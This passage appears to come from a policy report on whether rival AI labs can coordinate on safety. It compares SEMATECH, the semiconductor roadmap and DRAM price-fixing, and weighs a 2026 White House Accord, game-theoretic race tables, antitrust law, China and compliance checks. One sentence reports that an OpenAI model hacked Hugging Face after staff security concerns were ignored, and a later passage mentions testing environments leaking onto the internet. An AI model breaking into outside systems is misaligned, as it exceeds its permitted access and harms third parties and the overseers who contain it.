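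A record of decisions would be the hardest thing to get. Whenever a lab released or delayed a model, it would have to write down its reasons, including what it expected its rivals to do, and note each time it relied on a rival clause. Labs have good commercial reasons to keep such a record private. Outside evaluators working inside the company could read it and publish a summary, and the White House has encouraged labs to let them in (see "Agreements among rivals in chips and in AI"). METR's report on Anthropic shows how much a lab may remove from such a summary. As a compromise, the lab could publish the full record a year or two later, when the models it covers are obsolete and rivals could learn little from it.

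## Agreements among rivals in chips and in AI

Anthropic now offers to take some precautions if its rivals do the same, so it matters whether competing firms can reach such agreements and keep them. Chipmakers have pooled research and planned new nodes together, and some memory makers were taken to court for fixing prices. AI labs have so far agreed to audits but not to any limit on how fast they develop AI.

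### What SEMATECH members would share

By the mid-1980s Japanese companies had overtaken American ones in world chip sales. In 1987 American chipmakers responded by forming a research consortium called SEMATECH. Its 14 members accounted for 80% of US chip sales and paid half of its budget of roughly $240 million a year, according to Reason's *DRAM Scam* (1992), a critical magazine article. The Defense Department's research agency contributed $100 million, and state and local governments also contributed.

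SEMATECH's members first planned to develop manufacturing processes together, but they were reluctant to show one another their best methods. SEMATECH instead paid chipmaking equipment companies to improve their tools and set standards for how the machines connect. About 80% of its research money went to projects meant to produce usable results within one to three years, according to *Models for an Ultraviolet-C Research and Development Consortium*.

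A consortium can raise or lower its members' research spending. If firms neglect research because the benefits leak to rivals, joining can commit them to doing more of it. If they have all been paying for the same work, pooling lets them spend less. Irwin and Klenow (1996) tested these explanations by comparing the research spending of members and other American chipmakers, allowing for differences between firms, years and firms' ages. Members cut their research spending by about $300 million a year, according to the working paper, *High Tech R&D Subsidies*. That is more than SEMATECH's whole budget and supports the second explanation. It also weakens the case for the subsidy, since companies already have a financial reason to share research that they would otherwise duplicate. SEMATECH did continue after its federal funding ended in 1996.

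The finding is not very secure. *SEMATECH Revisited*, a 2003 reassessment by Kenneth Flamm and Qifei Wang, describes the effect on members' spending as small and only marginally significant. The members were also mostly the largest firms, so they may have differed from other firms in ways the comparison missed.

A safety consortium of AI labs could save money in the same way. If several labs are building the same test for whether a model can help make a biological weapon, they could share one test and each spend less without increasing the danger. But most of the benefit of preventing shared harm goes to outsiders, so labs would also have to commit to spending more than each would choose alone. SEMATECH is not good evidence that a consortium can make firms do that.

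### A shared timetable for new nodes

The American chip industry also began publishing a joint plan for future nodes in the early 1990s. It became the International Technology Roadmap for Semiconductors in 1999, according to *Will Future Measurement Needs of the Semiconductor Industry Be Met?*

A new node needs new lithography machines, masks, light-sensitive coatings and measuring tools at about the same time, and different companies make them. A toolmaker that finished two years before the others would have had nobody to sell to. The roadmap dealt with this in four steps:

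1. Engineers from chipmakers, suppliers and research institutes set a target year for each node.
2. They worked out what every tool and material would have to do by then.
3. They marked in red the requirements that nobody yet knew how to meet.
4. Suppliers and research funders worked on the gaps, and the engineers revised the plan every year or two.

Companies agreed on dates but kept their methods to themselves. Flamm has argued that this coordination helped speed up the industry. New nodes arrived about every three years until the mid-1990s, and about every two years after that. Each node roughly doubles the number of transistors in a given area, so if the cost of a wafer stays the same, the cost of a transistor falls by 21% a year on a three-year cycle and 29% a year on a two-year cycle. Over ten years, it falls to a tenth of its starting level on the slower cycle and a thirty-second on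 the faster one.

*Technology Roadmaps for Compound Semiconductors* reports that many observers attributed the chip industry's average growth of 15% a year in the 1990s to shared planning. But demand for personal computers was booming then, and Intel and AMD were competing hard, so it is difficult to say how much the roadmap contributed. Chipmakers also tried to beat the roadmap's dates, and later editions moved some of those dates earlier.

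This agreement about pace covered most of the chip industry and slowed nobody. It needed no penalties because a chipmaker gained by having its suppliers ready on time. A limit on AI research would be much harder to keep, because each lab could gain by breaking it.

### How memory makers fixed prices

Between 1999 and 2002, several makers of DRAM memory chips shared the prices they planned to quote to large computer companies, including Dell, Compaq and Apple, and agreed to keep them up. Micron cooperated with the US Justice Department in return for immunity, and four other makers pleaded guilty. Samsung paid $300 million, Hynix $185 million, Infineon $160 million and Elpida $84 million. Several executives went to prison. In 2010 the European Commission fined nine makers a further €331 million.

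The same companies met legally at JEDEC, the standards body, to agree on how memory chips should work. An official who knows only that rivals meet regularly can't tell whether the meetings are legal, and the memory case is a good reason to be suspicious.

In 2018 buyers accused Samsung, SK Hynix and Micron of agreeing to limit production. American courts dismissed the case because firms in a concentrated market can act alike without an agreement. Two AI labs that each slowed down after watching the other, as in Fudenberg and Koh's model, would probably be in a similar legal position. Labs that met to arrange a slowdown would be taking a greater legal risk.

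### The White House Accord

On 29 September 2026 President Trump and executives from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, xAI and Nvidia signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, using the term Trump prefers for AI. Mascellino (2026), in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*, describes four layers of controls that companies should set up:

1. Internal controls monitor a model's abilities and alignment during training and use, cover cyber, biological and chemical dangers, and keep the model from breaking into other systems.
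2. An internal team checks that the controls work and that staff fix any problems.
3. An independent auditor or evaluator from outside the company assesses the controls.
4. An independent committee of the board receives reports from all of them and makes sure that the company acts.

The companies also agreed to meet regularly to set safety standards. The accord leaves open the possibility of turning these steps into law, but it has no penalties and no limit on how fast labs develop AI. Gan points out that it also doesn't require labs to publish audit results. Trump called it "morally binding". Basu (2026) reports in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* that Amodei called it only "a start".

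That same day, The New York Times reported that OpenAI had ignored staff concerns about its models' security months before the company's AI hacked Hugging Face, a site where developers share models. Duball's *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments* summarises emails in which executives called for faster testing. An outside auditor reporting to the board could have taken such concerns past those executives. But the board would still have decided what to do about them, and rivals and customers might never have found out. JEDEC, by contrast, has large buyers among its members.

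### One lab slowing down alone

Using the race model described earlier, Gan concludes that the accord would not slow the labs. Each lab would still choose its own research share, and arriving earlier would still improve its odds of winning the prize.

Gan also calculates what happens if one of three labs voluntarily slows down, starting from the same main case of 50% research and a 75% chance of catastrophe.

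| Research share of the careful lab | Research share its two rivals choose | Chance of catastrophe if one lab slows | Chance if all three slow | Share of the full benefit that one lab achieves |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 46% | 68% | 52% | 30% |
| 5% | 44% | 65% | 40% | 28% |
| 0.06% (the coordinated pace) | 35% | 57% | 6% | 27% |

Most of the benefit in the last row comes from the careful lab's own restraint. Each lab accounts for a third of the industry's danger, and nearly eliminating one lab's share would lower the chance of catastrophe from 75% to about 61%. The rivals also slow down a little, which lowers it to 57%. They do so because the careful lab is hardly competing any more, which leaves each of them with only one serious competitor.

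By Gan's formulas, the careful lab arrives about four years after its rivals, and its chance of winning the prize drops from one third to about 1%. Even after counting the lower risk of catastrophe, its expected payoff is about a fifth lower than if it had kept racing. If all three labs slowed together, each lab's expected payoff would be more than three times what it is in the race. But a voluntary pledge to slow down would not hold, because each lab could then gain by speeding up again.

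Rivals might respond to a small act of restraint by speeding up. In Gan's model with three labs, this happens if the prize is worth less than three times what each lab keeps regardless of who wins. In Gan's main case, the prize is worth exactly three times that amount.

### More safety research without a speed limit

Audits could still lower the risk if they pushed labs to do more safety research. Gan tests this by raising every lab's safety share and letting the labs choose their research shares again.

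| Computing spent on safety | Research share racing labs choose | Chance of catastrophe, racing | Chance of catastrophe, common rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 50% | 75% | 5.8% |
| 10% | 58.9% | 67.5% | 5.0% |
| 25% | 75% | 53.6% | 4.1% |

Labs race faster as safety improves, because another month of delay prevents less harm. Gan's formulas imply that if labs had kept research at 50% while putting 25% into safety, the chance of catastrophe would have fallen to about 46%. The faster race cancels roughly a quarter of the gain. Most of the remaining danger would exist even without the speedup, because labs racing at the original speed would still have little time to learn how to make each new model safe.

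These figures depend on Gan's guesses about how much safety research achieves. They also leave out the most direct benefit of an audit, finding a broken control before it causes harm. A lab could fix a testing environment that leaks onto the internet without devoting a quarter of its computers to safety.

### Who gains from a common rule

A common rule would do far more than the accord in Gan's model, but the largest labs might write it to suit themselves. In August 2026 OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia and other companies met the US government to discuss rules for frontier models. Nolan (2026) reports in *Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private* that smaller labs were unhappy that the rulebook was staying private.

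Audits also cost a small lab proportionally more. If the four layers cost $50 million a year, that would be about 0.3% of the $16 billion a year that Anthropic was spending on research computing in the second quarter, but 10% of a smaller lab's $500 million research budget. A cap on the share of computing used for research would favor the lab with the most computers. If every lab could use 10%, that lab would still do the most research, and a smaller one could no longer catch up by devoting a larger share of its computing to research.

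Some officials value the rivalry among labs. Ryan Baasch, a White House economic adviser, said in March that the country was "blessed to have at least five frontier AI labs" and welcomed their weekly leapfrogging, according to Bloomberg Law's *Antitrust Agencies Should Be Wary of AI Scrutiny, Official Says* (2026). Baasch is right that customers benefit from the leapfrogging, but in the race models it also makes labs cut corners. Which effect matters more depends on how dangerous the AI models are. If Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues are right that a few well-funded firms are safer than many, a rule that protected incumbents might reduce the risk while concentrating power.

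### Antitrust law

SEMATECH had legal protection that an agreement among AI labs might lack. A 1984 law, now the National Cooperative Research and Production Act, requires American courts to weigh the benefits of a joint research venture against its harm to competition. Price-fixing, by contrast, is illegal whatever its benefits. The law also covers some work on standards, but it is much less clear that it would protect an agreement to do less research.

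Gan thinks regulators can distinguish limits on research from agreements on prices or output. Labs under a research cap would shift computing power from research to serving customers, so they would sell more of their existing models, while a cartel sells less. But customers would wait longer for better models, and Gan's model doesn't include prices, so it can't measure that loss.

Rivals can also use an agreement to hold safety back. In 1969 American carmakers settled a case in which the government accused them of agreeing not to compete in developing pollution controls. A shared AI rule could also hold safety back if it stopped a lab from offering more protection than the others.

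The law firm Crowell & Moring has already warned that the accord's regular meetings may cause antitrust concerns, according to Gan. *Enabling Frontier Lab Coordination to Mitigate AI Safety Risks* (2025) proposes new legislation and guidance from regulators. A law that set the limit itself would avoid most of the antitrust problem, because the labs could obey it without agreeing with one another. But Duball reports that Trump still opposes federal AI legislation and that Congress is at an impasse.

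### Rivals abroad

An American rule would not bind Chinese labs, and an agreement with China seems unlikely soon. Brookings' *A summer of AI summits reveals a widening US-China divide* (2026) describes the two countries moving apart even as the G7 and the United Nations held meetings on AI governance.

The best Chinese open-weight models are only months behind the leading closed ones. If American labs waited a year while Chinese labs kept their current pace, the Chinese labs would take the lead, and the danger would come from models the rule doesn't cover. A delay short enough to protect the American lead would last only months, and would reduce the risk less than the one-year delay for every lab in Gan's main case.

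The delay would do less harm if Chinese labs depend heavily on distillation, because it would slow them too, but nobody has measured how fast they would progress on their own.

### Checking that labs comply

Even if a rule bound every lab, each would be tempted to cheat, because a lab that secretly moved ahead while the others slowed down would improve its odds of winning.

A very strict limit on capability research makes cheating hard to detect. Under Gan's coordinated rule, each lab puts 0.06% of its computing power into capability research. Gan's formula for arrival dates implies that a lab using 0.25% would finish about a year before the others. To catch it, inspectors would have to notice a shift of less than 0.2% of the lab's computing power.

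Chipmakers would have found it much harder to hide an early node than AI labs would to hide a training run. A leading-edge factory is hard to conceal, and anyone can take apart a finished chip to measure its transistors. Data centres are just as visible, but the same processors can serve customers and train a secret model, so inspectors would need records of what the processors were doing.

A looser limit would be easier to police. If the delay can't exceed a year, the best common limit would let each lab put 7.7% of its computing power into research. A lab that cheated would then have to use about 50% of its computing power to finish a year early. But this limit would still leave a 47% chance of catastrophe.
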